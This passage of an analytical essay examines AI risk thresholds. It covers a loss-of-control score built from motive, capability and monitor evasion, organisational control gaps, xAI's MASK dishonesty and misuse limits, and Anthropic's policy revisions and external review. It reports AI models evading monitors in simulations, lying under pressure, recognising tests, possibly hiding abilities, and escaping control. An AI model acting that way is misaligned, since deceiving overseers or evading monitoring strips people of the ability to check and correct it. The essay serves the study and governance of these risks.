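OpenAI has two frameworks that could contain such a rule. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models subject to the EU AI Act, and OpenAI says its *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. In a separate policy statement, OpenAI calls for international standards on "when and how development should slow or stop".

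### A score from 13 behaviours

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to assess the risk of loss of control before an incident. It divides the risk into three factors: misaligned motive, the capability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. It uses 29 tests to measure 13 aspects of these factors, such as power-seeking, cyber skills and deception.

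The overall score is the product of a model's scores for motive, capability and ability to evade monitoring, because a model needs all three to be dangerous. A model that scores 0.5 for motive, 0.8 for capability and 0.1 for evasion has an overall score of 0.04. Doubling its evasion score would double the overall score. A model with no misaligned motive scores zero, however capable it is.

To test whether the score predicts behaviour, Huang and colleagues ran 13 models through 400 simulated cases. In one case, a model running short of memory could shut down another program to free resources for itself. A case counted as a failure only if the model completed the harmful task and an older AI model, GPT-4.1, detected nothing wrong in the record.

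The scores correlated at 0.84 with the models' average failure rates. Gemini 3 Pro failed more often than GPT-5.2 despite having similar capabilities, which Huang and colleagues attribute to Gemini 3 Pro's ability to evade monitoring. They also found that letting some of Alibaba's Qwen models reason before answering made them more capable but strengthened their misaligned motives. Extra training and monitoring aimed at a model's weaknesses reduced its failures.

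These results are promising, but 13 models is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.54 to 0.95, and the true uncertainty is larger because five of the models belong to the Qwen family. The correlation for particular models in particular scenarios was 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation in failures.

The simulations also strongly encouraged some models to fail. In one case, the instructions told the model to keep a hidden copy of malicious code, so a failure partly reflected obedience to a harmful instruction rather than the model's own tendencies. Better monitors might also have caught some of the failures.

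A developer could use a high score to select models for closer scrutiny, as regulators use training computation, although the score doesn't translate into a probability of losing control in the real world. The developer should then look at the score for each aspect as well as the overall score, because an average can hide a serious weakness. If a model scored 0.9 on deception and 0.1 on the four other kinds of evasion, its average for evasion would be only 0.26.

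### Analysing the company as well as the model

Carlucci and colleagues instead study the organisation around the model. They define loss of control inside a company as the point when people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. A model with no dangerous goals could still contribute to this if reviewers came to trust its code too readily or monitors reacted too slowly.

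Researchers applied three methods from systems engineering to an imaginary AI company whose coding agents can change its software. They used the first to look for gaps in the company's published rules, and the second to look for ways a control, such as an order to stop, could fail or come too late. They used the third to examine how ordinary variations in daily work could slowly weaken the safeguards.

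The delay in monitoring shows why this approach is useful. According to the analysis of published rules, a 30-minute delay may be too long given how fast agents act. An agent that took one action every ten seconds would complete 180 actions in that time. Even a monitor that detected every harmful action could therefore fail to prevent harm, and a test of the model alone wouldn't show this.

The review of published rules found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. Companies describe their monitoring and access controls in some detail, but say much less about who sets the policies behind them. Carlucci and colleagues found a named authority to expand a model's use, but none to reduce it. The documents also didn't name anyone responsible for ordering a pause.

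These findings come from public documents about several companies, so a given gap may not exist in practice at any of them. Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts would probably identify different hazards with the same methods. The methods don't produce a probability or a score, so they can't determine how much risk is acceptable. They can show whether a threshold would have any effect. For example, if a company detects a dangerous model at 2 a.m., the threshold only helps if someone on duty has the authority to switch the model off.

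## Deciding whether misuse and loss of control should meet the same threshold

A developer that limits both misuse and loss of control has to decide whether to accept as much risk from one as from the other. Few have published figures showing what they decided. The main exception is xAI, the maker of the Grok models, which for a time had a numerical limit for each of the two risks.

### xAI's two limits

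In its August framework, xAI (2025) set two conditions for deploying a model. To limit misuse, the model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a set that xAI developed with SecureBio. To limit loss of control, it had to lie in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on the MASK honesty test.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared five developers' frameworks in November 2025 and found that xAI had not tied either number to a threat scenario or to particular safeguards.

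xAI (2025) kept both limits when it revised the framework in December, but the version effective from 30 June 2026 has neither. xAI (2026) now promises to judge whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, with a margin of safety. It mentions risk tiers but gives no figures for them, and says the probabilities of particular loss-of-control scenarios are difficult to predict.

xAI released Grok 4.20 while the limits still applied. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives a dishonesty rate of 27% on a modified version of MASK, compared with 43% for Grok 4. Grok 4.20 can also run as several agents working together, but xAI published no MASK result for this mode because the test interferes with the agents' instructions. Nobody outside the company can use the card to check the misuse limit, because xAI says only that a filter refuses "almost all" direct requests for restricted knowledge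 and doesn't give a rate.

The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* describes an earlier case in which xAI said the MASK result of its coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, was not a serious concern because few people would use the model as a general assistant. The post points out that the limit had no exception for coding models.

### What MASK measures

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model believes and is meant to mislead. To find out what a model believes, they ask it about a fact several times in neutral terms, for example whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. They then put the model in a situation that rewards a false answer, such as drafting a statement for someone who wants the rate to look lower. If the model's neutral answers are consistent and its answer in that situation contradicts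 them, they count it as a lie.

The test doesn't count evasive answers or refusals as lies, so a model that dodged every question would have a dishonesty rate of zero. It also doesn't cover deception by omission. Another AI model scores the responses, and its scores matched human scoring in 86% of 150 sampled cases.

Ren and colleagues report rates for ten leading models of the time, from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Only Grok 2 and DeepSeek-V3 exceeded 50%, so the other eight would have met xAI's limit.

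*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure in the test. In one, the model receives private facts and is encouraged to tell the user something else. In others, a person asks it to make up statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods or write disinformation. A model that writes disinformation on request is following instructions, which is closer to misuse than to loss of control. xAI's limit for loss of control therefore partly measured misuse.

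The critical post, republished on the AI Lab Watch newsletter, says that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". That may be a little too strong, since a model that readily lies would be harder to supervise. But a model could score well on MASK and still copy itself to outside computers, because MASK doesn't test for that behavior.

Neither of xAI's figures is a probability of catastrophe. The answer rate doesn't measure how many people will ask, how much an answer would help them or how many of them would carry out an attack. The dishonesty rate doesn't measure how often a lie would lead to anything worse. Both rates also depend on the choice of questions. If xAI added 100 obviously harmful requests that the model always refuses to a set of 100 harder ones, the answer rate would halve, but the model would be no safer. A limit of 1 in 20 is therefore not ten times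 as strict as a limit of 1 in 2, and readers can't tell from the two figures which hazard xAI was more willing to accept.

### Reasons for different limits

There are several reasons to treat misuse and loss of control differently. Some favor more caution about misuse, and others favor more caution about loss of control. Some also affect the estimate of the risk more than the limit on it.

Misuse adds to an existing danger, while loss of control creates a new one. People have made nerve agents without AI, so a very strict limit on the total risk of chemical attack might be impossible for any developer to meet. Misuse would then need a looser limit than loss of control. This problem disappears if the limit applies only to marginal risk, meaning the risk that the AI adds. Koessler and colleagues prefer this approach for existing dangers. Responsibility still favours a stricter limit on loss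 of control, even though the harm to victims is the same whoever is to blame. The developer may be the only one to blame when a model escapes, but shares the blame with the attacker when someone misuses it.

Other people and defences stand between a model and a successful attack. xAI lists steps at which an attacker would need help, such as getting round supply controls or obtaining a pathogen, and tries to stop its models from helping with any of them. An attacker who gets an answer anyway may still fail to buy the materials, or the police may find him first. These obstacles are a good reason to loosen the limit on what a model can do or how often it answers, but not to accept more deaths, because a proper estimate of deaths already allows for the attackers who fail.

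xAI has no similar list of steps for loss of control, and calls the exact scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". An escaped model would face obstacles too, since it would need computers to run on and somebody might notice. xAI observes that many of these scenarios depend on hacking skills, which it already tracks because of misuse. Better defences against hackers could therefore reduce both risks.

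Copies of one model may also fail together. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping control in a given year. If they fail independently, an average of one copy escapes each year, and staff can deal with it. If they all share a flaw that a single event could trigger, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that all of them escape at once. The average number of escapes is the same, but staff who can stop one copy may be unable to stop 1,000. The risk of joint failure calls for a stricter limit on each copy, as it does for buildings that one earthquake could damage on the same day. Misuse differs only in degree, because a jailbreak that works on one copy will often work on the others and can spread online.

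The strongest reason for a stricter limit on loss of control is that it may be irreversible. A regulator can tighten a lax limit after a few attacks, but not after an event that permanently ends human control, so the limit on loss of control needs a larger margin from the start. This reason doesn't apply to every loss of control, since people regained control of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. It also applies to some misuse, such as an engineered pandemic, which could do permanent damage.

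Dangerous ability is also easier to test than disposition. A model either solves a virology problem or doesn't, although it may hide what it can do. Testing disposition means creating a situation in which the model might misbehave, and it may behave better if it recognises the test. In xAI's automated audit, Grok 4.20 mentioned 9% of the time that it might be in a test. xAI warns that the model may sometimes have noticed without saying so.

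Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and never suspects a test in ordinary use. If it recognises 9% of tests, its true rate of misbehaviour is about 10% higher than the measured rate. If it recognises 90%, the true rate is ten times the measured rate. A regulator should therefore require a lower measured rate for loss of control than for misuse to be confident of the same level of risk. Loosening the limit because the evidence is so hard to collect, as a developer might propose, would apply the loosest limit to the hazard that people understand least.

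### The case for a common limit

The main argument for a common limit is that equal harm deserves equal protection. Someone killed by an engineered virus loses as much whether a terrorist made it with a chatbot's help or an AI system arranged its release without being told to. A developer that wants to accept more deaths from one cause should have to give a reason that applies more to that cause and justifies the size of the gap, as with earthquakes and snow.

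A common unit would also let developers direct their effort where it reduces risk most. Suppose another $1 million spent on filters would prevent two expected deaths a year from misuse, while the same amount spent on monitoring would prevent five from loss of control. The money should go to monitoring, but a developer can't make that comparison if it measures misuse by the number of harmful answers and loss of control by the number of lies.

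Separate measures also make it hard to judge a change that affects both hazards. xAI suggests that Grok 4.20 may be more honest than Grok 4 because it follows instructions better. But following instructions better also made it more vulnerable to system prompts (an operator's standing instructions to a model) that encouraged misuse. In tests with such prompts, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 32% of cases and Grok 4 in 16%. The same improvement may therefore have reduced the risk of loss of control and increased the risk of misuse, and separate thresholds can't show whether the total risk rose or fell.

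Some frameworks already use the same definitions for misuse and loss of control. In August 2025, xAI focused its misuse policy on events that would kill more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, but it set no equivalent for loss of control. Its December version adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk, which uses the same minimum harm for both. In Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the test for every catastrophic scenario is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to it. Neither definition sets a probability, so either company could still accept far more risk from one hazard than the other.

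Hazards measured in the same unit can still have different limits. Suppose a company estimates that its model adds 18 expected deaths a year from misuse and two from loss of control. The model would fail if each hazard had a limit of ten, but pass if the two had a combined limit of 20. The FAA sets a combined limit of this kind for rocket launches. A combined limit would let the company reduce whichever risk costs less to reduce. But outsiders would find the loss-of-control estimate harder to check than the misuse estimate, and a company that underestimated loss of control could use the difference to justify more risk from misuse. Separate limits prevent this, which seems worth some inefficiency while the estimates are so poor.

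### Ten expected deaths a year

Suppose a regulator allows a model to add ten expected deaths a year through misuse, the result of the uplift calculation with safeguards in place, and applies the same limit to loss of control. If loss of control would kill all eight billion people, its permitted probability is

10 / 8,000,000,000 = 1.25 × 10<sup>−9</sup> a year

This is 1.25 in a billion, between Russell's two proposed limits for extinction. If loss of control would kill 1,000 people instead, the permitted probability is 10 / 1,000, or 1 in 100 a year.

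| Deaths if people lose control | Permitted chance per year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 8 billion | 1.25 in a billion |

The permitted probability differs by a factor of eight million between the top and bottom rows, although the limit on expected deaths is the same. Two people could agree that misuse and loss of control deserve equal treatment and still disagree enormously about what probability of loss of control to permit, because one imagines a serious accident and the other imagines extinction.

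Even a small chance of extinction can dominate the average death toll. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 losses of control would kill 1,000 people and the other would kill everyone. The average is then about eight million deaths, and the permitted probability of losing control falls from 1 in 100 a year to about 1 in 800,000. A developer that wants the 1 in 100 limit has to show that its model could not cause extinction, and a record of minor incidents doesn't show that.

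Equal limits can also both be too lax. If HSE's figure for industrial sites is extended so that the allowed frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths (a slope of −1), it allows an accident that kills 1,000 people once in 100,000 years rather than once a century. An average has the same weaknesses as expected value for judging extinction risk.

A regulator could deal with these problems by basing the limits on the harm, whether or not a person intended it. Misuse and loss of control would share one limit on added deaths when society could recover, and a much lower ceiling on the probability of permanent catastrophe. An engineered pandemic that threatened civilisation would have to meet the lower ceiling, while a runaway agent that could only damage a company's servers would not.

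### The charge of unjustified confidence

A common limit for misuse and loss of control is only as useful as the risk estimates that developers compare with it. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that developers' frameworks don't produce such estimates. The essay appeared in a series by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, though the series presents only the authors' views.

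Collman and colleagues reviewed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, published between December 2023 and March 2025. None specified how much residual risk the company would accept or how it would estimate probabilities. The companies listed dangers they could foresee and tested for those, but didn't allow for the chance that they had missed a danger or that a test had missed an ability. Collman and colleagues argue that this is especially unsafe with a system that may find and exploit gaps. If an adversary looks for the weakest point, defences that cover 99% of possible routes might stop only 1% of attacks.

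Collman and colleagues use the example of MASK, which xAI described as a test to "evaluate honesty in LLMs". A good score shows only that the testers found little lying in the situations they tested. Collman and colleagues accept this as some evidence of honesty elsewhere, but say a safety framework should estimate how far the result applies to other situations.

This criticism also affects the comparison between hazards. Suppose a company limits its estimated deaths to ten a year for each hazard. If it has identified 90% of the misuse risk but only 10% of the loss-of-control risk, the true figures are about 11 deaths a year for misuse and 100 for loss of control. The company is then accepting nine times as much risk from the hazard it understands less well, even though the two limits are the same. To treat the hazards equally, it would have to include an allowance for unknown routes to harm.

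Developers can reply that any such allowance would be a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar objection to forecasts of extinction, and a precise-looking guess could give false reassurance. Collman and colleagues answer that a rough estimate, such as a 5% chance of catastrophe by an unforeseen route, is still much more informative than no estimate, because 20%, 2% and 0.2% call for very different decisions. They want companies to publish the numbers so that others can challenge them. That is a good argument for publishing a range, but a range nobody can verify is a weak basis for deciding that a company has met the threshold.

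Another reply is that the frameworks have changed. OpenAI replaced the version that Collman and colleagues reviewed, and xAI now promises to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, as the EU Code requires. But the Code sets no maximum, and xAI has removed its only two numerical limits. Those limits would hardly have satisfied Collman and colleagues, because neither measured the risk that remained.

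Collman and colleagues also believe that superintelligent AI would most likely lead to disaster and that an honest estimate would show the companies should stop. Someone who finds this too pessimistic can still accept their point about residual risk, which applies equally to a company that thinks the danger is small.

### Risks that belong to neither category

A debate about two hazards can divert attention from the others. Maynard (2026), in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, compares the safety and legal compliance documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. He argues that a company tends to keep a risk in its own framework if it can measure and audit the risk, the harm is severe enough, and managing it doesn't create too great a competitive disadvantage. He calls the risks that drop out "orphan risks".

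Maynard's main example is persuasion. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, treated it as seriously as cyberattacks, with its own scale from low to critical. OpenAI removed it in April 2025, saying that it didn't fit a framework for specified severe harms and that the company would deal with it through usage policies and investigations of misuse. In May 2026 much of the same risk returned as "harmful manipulation" in a framework that OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian and European law. Maynard finds little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown, and concludes that regulators had begun to influence the list.

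OpenAI's reason for the removal is partly convincing. A framework that covered every possible harm would give managers little help in deciding when to stop a release, and a company can manage a risk outside its main framework. But outsiders can't hold a company to a threshold it hasn't published, which is Maynard's objection to leaving persuasion to internal policies. The return of the category also shows that a law can lead a company to take responsibility for a risk. OpenAI now has risk tiers for manipulation alongside those for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, although Maynard notes that the company calls its manipulation work exploratory.

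Collman and colleagues object to a similar omission by Anthropic, which said in 2025 that it didn't yet understand highly persuasive models well enough to include them in its commitments. They think Anthropic could have justified leaving these models out by showing that the risk was below a stated level, but not by saying that it didn't understand the risk.

A common limit on expected deaths could miss serious harms that don't kill anyone. A campaign that used AI to mislead millions of voters might cause no deaths, and it would then count as zero however much it damaged an election. A regulator that adopts such a limit for both misuse and loss of control would therefore need other criteria for harms like this.

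## Checking that a threshold is met, and revising it

A limit on expected deaths or on the probability of a catastrophe restrains a developer only if someone can tell whether the developer has met it.

### Counting trials without a failure

The most direct check is to repeat an activity many times and count the failures. If each trial fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. When p is small, it is

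p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

To show that a probability is below 1 in a million, a tester therefore needs about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million in total.

Suppose a developer gives an AI agent 10,000 test tasks and it never tries to get round its controls. The upper bound on its rate of attempts is 3 in 10,000, so over a million tasks a day it might still try 300 times. This bound assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the 10,000 tasks are slight variations on 100 situations, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials, which would give a bound of 3%.

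### Building an estimate from components

Engineers can't run a nuclear plant three million times, so they test the parts and combine the results in a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident. They multiply the probabilities of independent failures that must happen together, and add the probabilities of rare failures that could each cause the accident alone.

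Suppose the fans in a road tunnel stop during a fire if both power supplies fail or if a switch sticks. Each supply fails 1 time in 1,000 and the switch sticks 1 time in a million. The probability that the fans stop is about

(1/1,000 × 1/1,000) + 1/1,000,000 = 2 in a million

About 3,000 tests without a failure would show that a supply's failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. For the switch, the maker could pool the records of thousands of identical switches.

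The multiplication is valid only if the supplies fail independently. If 5% of one supply's failures come from a cause that also disables the other, such as a flooded cable duct, both fail about 50 times in a million. The total rises to about 52 in a million, or 26 times the first estimate. Testing each supply separately wouldn't reveal this, because each would still fail 1 time in 1,000.

An AI model's safeguards may fail for the same reason, because a model that can deceive its monitors may also be able to deceive its testers. A fault tree also leaves out any route to an accident that its makers didn't think of, so the chance that the analysis is wrong can easily exceed the accident probability it gives.

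### The average or a cautious estimate

Analysts are usually unsure of the true risk, so a regulator has to decide which of their estimates to compare with the limit. It could use the average of the possible values, weighted by how likely each is, or a cautious figure such as the 95th percentile, which the analysts are 95% sure the risk doesn't exceed. The table applies a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year to two imaginary plants.

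| Plant | What the analysts believe | Average | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% chance that the risk is 1 in 100,000, 10% chance that it is 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 17,000, passes | 1 in 2,000, fails |
| B | 98% chance that the risk is 1 in a million, 2% chance that it is 1 in 100 | 1 in 5,000, fails | 1 in a million, passes |

The average suits a regulator with many plants, because it determines how many accidents to expect. The 95th percentile gives plant A's operator a reason to collect better evidence, since a study that ruled out the higher risk would let the plant pass. But it leaves out anything the analysts consider less than 5% likely, which is a serious weakness for catastrophic risks. A regulator can require a plant to pass both tests. The EU Code's safety margin also adds caution, but it doesn't specify a level of confidence.

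The choice between a central estimate and an upper bound already matters for AI. Anthropic's policy treats a doubling in the speed of AI progress as a threshold if automated research is a plausible cause. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The central estimate is just below the threshold and the upper bound is well above it, and the policy doesn't specify which to use.

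### Tests that miss what a model can do

A test can underestimate a model's ability if the testers don't get the model to perform at its best. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Such omissions can matter a great deal. For example, a model that solves a problem in 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have greatly underestimated its models, and began tracking these gaps.

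Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer, so that tests would give a warning before models reached a dangerous level. The October 2024 version removed the buffer's numerical size because the science of testing couldn't support a precise figure. It also required testers to try as hard to draw out a model's dangerous abilities as a likely attacker would.

Easy tests can lead evaluators to overestimate risk. Anthropic says its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so these tests can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that it is high.

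In its August 2026 report, Anthropic admits that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes and may have stronger hidden abilities. Either would make the risk look too low. The risk can also look too high if a model breaks rules because it thinks nothing in the test is real.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes plans to study models' internal workings and to run adversarial exercises that check its auditing methods. This work could uncover behaviour that a model hides during ordinary tests, but only if researchers can interpret what they find.

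### Experts who disagree and developers who gain

NASA's managers and engineers differed by a factor of 1,000 over the risk of losing a space shuttle. When experts differ that much, the method of combining their estimates can determine whether the risk is within the limit. Suppose three experts put a risk at 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and the limit is 1 in 1,000. The ordinary average is about 1 in 300, which exceeds the limit, but the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1 in 10,000, which is within it. A developer should therefore choose the method before it asks the experts.

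People close to the work can also misjudge it. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Although productivity differs from the speed of AI progress, and Anthropic's policy warns against confusing the two, employees' impressions clearly can't settle whether progress has doubled.

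A developer's interests usually favour a low estimate of risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes how Anthropic's old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could require expensive safeguards or a pause. Weaker consequences reduce this incentive, but they also make the threshold less useful.

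### Outside review

Outside reviewers can correct for a developer's interests if they are independent and see enough of the evidence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff. It requires outside review only if a risk report covers "highly capable" models and the public version omits information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk.

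METR has reviewed Anthropic's August report in two parts. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* says METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its reviews, though AI companies give it access to their models. Its funding makes it fairly independent, but it still needs the companies' cooperation.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. For the part on automated research, METR had far more access, including about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative,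 so METR could publish less of what it relied on than Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes could.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for carrying out the policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers to trust METR's judgement, and METR's own staff disagreed about some of the evidence.

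The review still produced a useful disagreement about whether Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded from the published version that Anthropic had already crossed it.

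On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based this claim on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build. A day earlier, Anthropic had said, though without certainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. They also show how hard it is to check a threshold that covers both.

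### Embedded evaluators

A reviewer who arrives after a report is finished sees what the company chooses to show. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to an employee's, can look for evidence themselves. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and proposes that the law require them, along with testing and audits.

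thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the commitment but says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets. thezvi also doubts that a law could define a risk report that a determined company couldn't manipulate. Embedded evaluators might notice such manipulation, but the public would benefit only if they could report it without the company's permission.

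### A fixed cycle and a changing policy

Testing may show that a threshold is too high or too low, so a standard also needs a way to revise it. ASCE publishes a new edition of its building standard every six years and accepts proposals from the public. It can also issue a supplement between editions, as it did for floods in 2023. Anthropic published five versions of its policy in less than five months of 2026.

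| Version | Effective date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | Dropped the pledge to pause, separated the company's plans from its advice to the industry, and introduced regular risk reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarified that the research threshold means doubling AI progress, not researchers' productivity, and that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
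| 3.3 | 26 May | Redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Narrowed the research threshold and changed the rules on who sees the full risk reports |

AI changes faster than snow loads do, so revising AI thresholds every six years would be too slow. But Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't provide for public comment before a change takes effect. The chief executive and responsible scaling officer propose each change, the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic publishes the new version by the day it takes effect.

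A single revision can make a threshold stricter in one respect and looser in another. In version 3.0, the threshold for new weapons concerned damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Version 3.3 made the threshold stricter by lowering the level of damage to one comparable to COVID-19. It also made the threshold looser, because a model now has to replace a scarce specialist rather than only help attackers significantly.

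### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe without safeguards that kept the risk at an acceptable level. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. It requires a delay only in certain cases, for example if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

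Besides the argument that a pause by one company could leave the least careful developers in front, Anthropic gave three reasons:

- Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Models came close to some of them, but tests couldn't show whether they had crossed, and this uncertainty made it harder to persuade others to act.
- The US government had moved slowly on AI safety and was giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
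- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that said security against the most capable states was not yet possible.

Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that doing so would have defeated their purpose.

Critics object mainly that people had relied on the pledge. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi says the company broke promises that had influenced many people's important decisions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reproduces Nathan Calvin's list of reasons to doubt the company's intentions, which includes the dropped commitment to slow down or stop.

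Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *responsible scaling policy v3*. He says Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if competitors did not make similar commitments. But he accepts that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

Williams and Freund, who speak for themselves rather than for GovAI, were negative at first but became more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also value the new risk reports, especially because they can cover models the company uses only internally. But they think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with an unacceptable risk, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without becoming more open. They also say the company still evaluates itself.

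Anthropic argues that a pause by one company might not make the world safer, but that argument doesn't rule out keeping less demanding commitments. Williams and Freund suggest, for example, that Anthropic could require its board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability.

### Telling a correction from a loosened limit

A revision that permits more risk can be justified. When engineers adopted risk-targeted earthquake maps, they lowered the design level near Charleston because the old maps had required more strength than the common risk target did. Such a change is a correction if those responsible give a reason, have new evidence for it, and decide before they know whether a particular building or model would fail the old limit. Otherwise, they may be moving the limit to fit the result.

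| Change | Stated reason | New evidence | Decided before the result was known |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCE's 2022 snow loads | The old loads gave uneven safety | Simulations for nearly 8,000 sites | Yes, for future buildings |
| Anthropic, May 2025: security rules no longer cover sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, so the effect on risk is small | None cited | Doubtful, since Anthropic first applied these rules that month |
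| Anthropic, February 2026: no pledge to pause | Competition, ambiguous tests and slow government action | Two years' experience with the policy | Partly, since models had come close to some thresholds |
| Anthropic, February 2026: nuclear and radiological risks removed | None in the policy, according to Williams and Freund | None cited | Unclear |
| Anthropic, July 2026: narrower research threshold | Steady or slowing progress need not lead to acceleration, even if AI is speeding up research | None cited, only further discussion | Disputed |

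The July change is difficult to judge. METR thinks models may already have crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the change took effect. But Anthropic still declared in November that it had met the threshold, even under the narrower definition.

The timing in February is more troubling. On 10 February, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to explain how it had reduced the resulting risks to an acceptable level. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the requirement, although Anthropic had already addressed the subject in a report on the risk of sabotage by its latest model.

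A developer could avoid such doubts by applying looser limits only to models it hasn't begun to train, and stricter limits immediately. If a limit were plainly mistaken, this rule could delay a safe model for months. The developer could then ask for an exception, and an outside reviewer could publish an opinion on it before the release.
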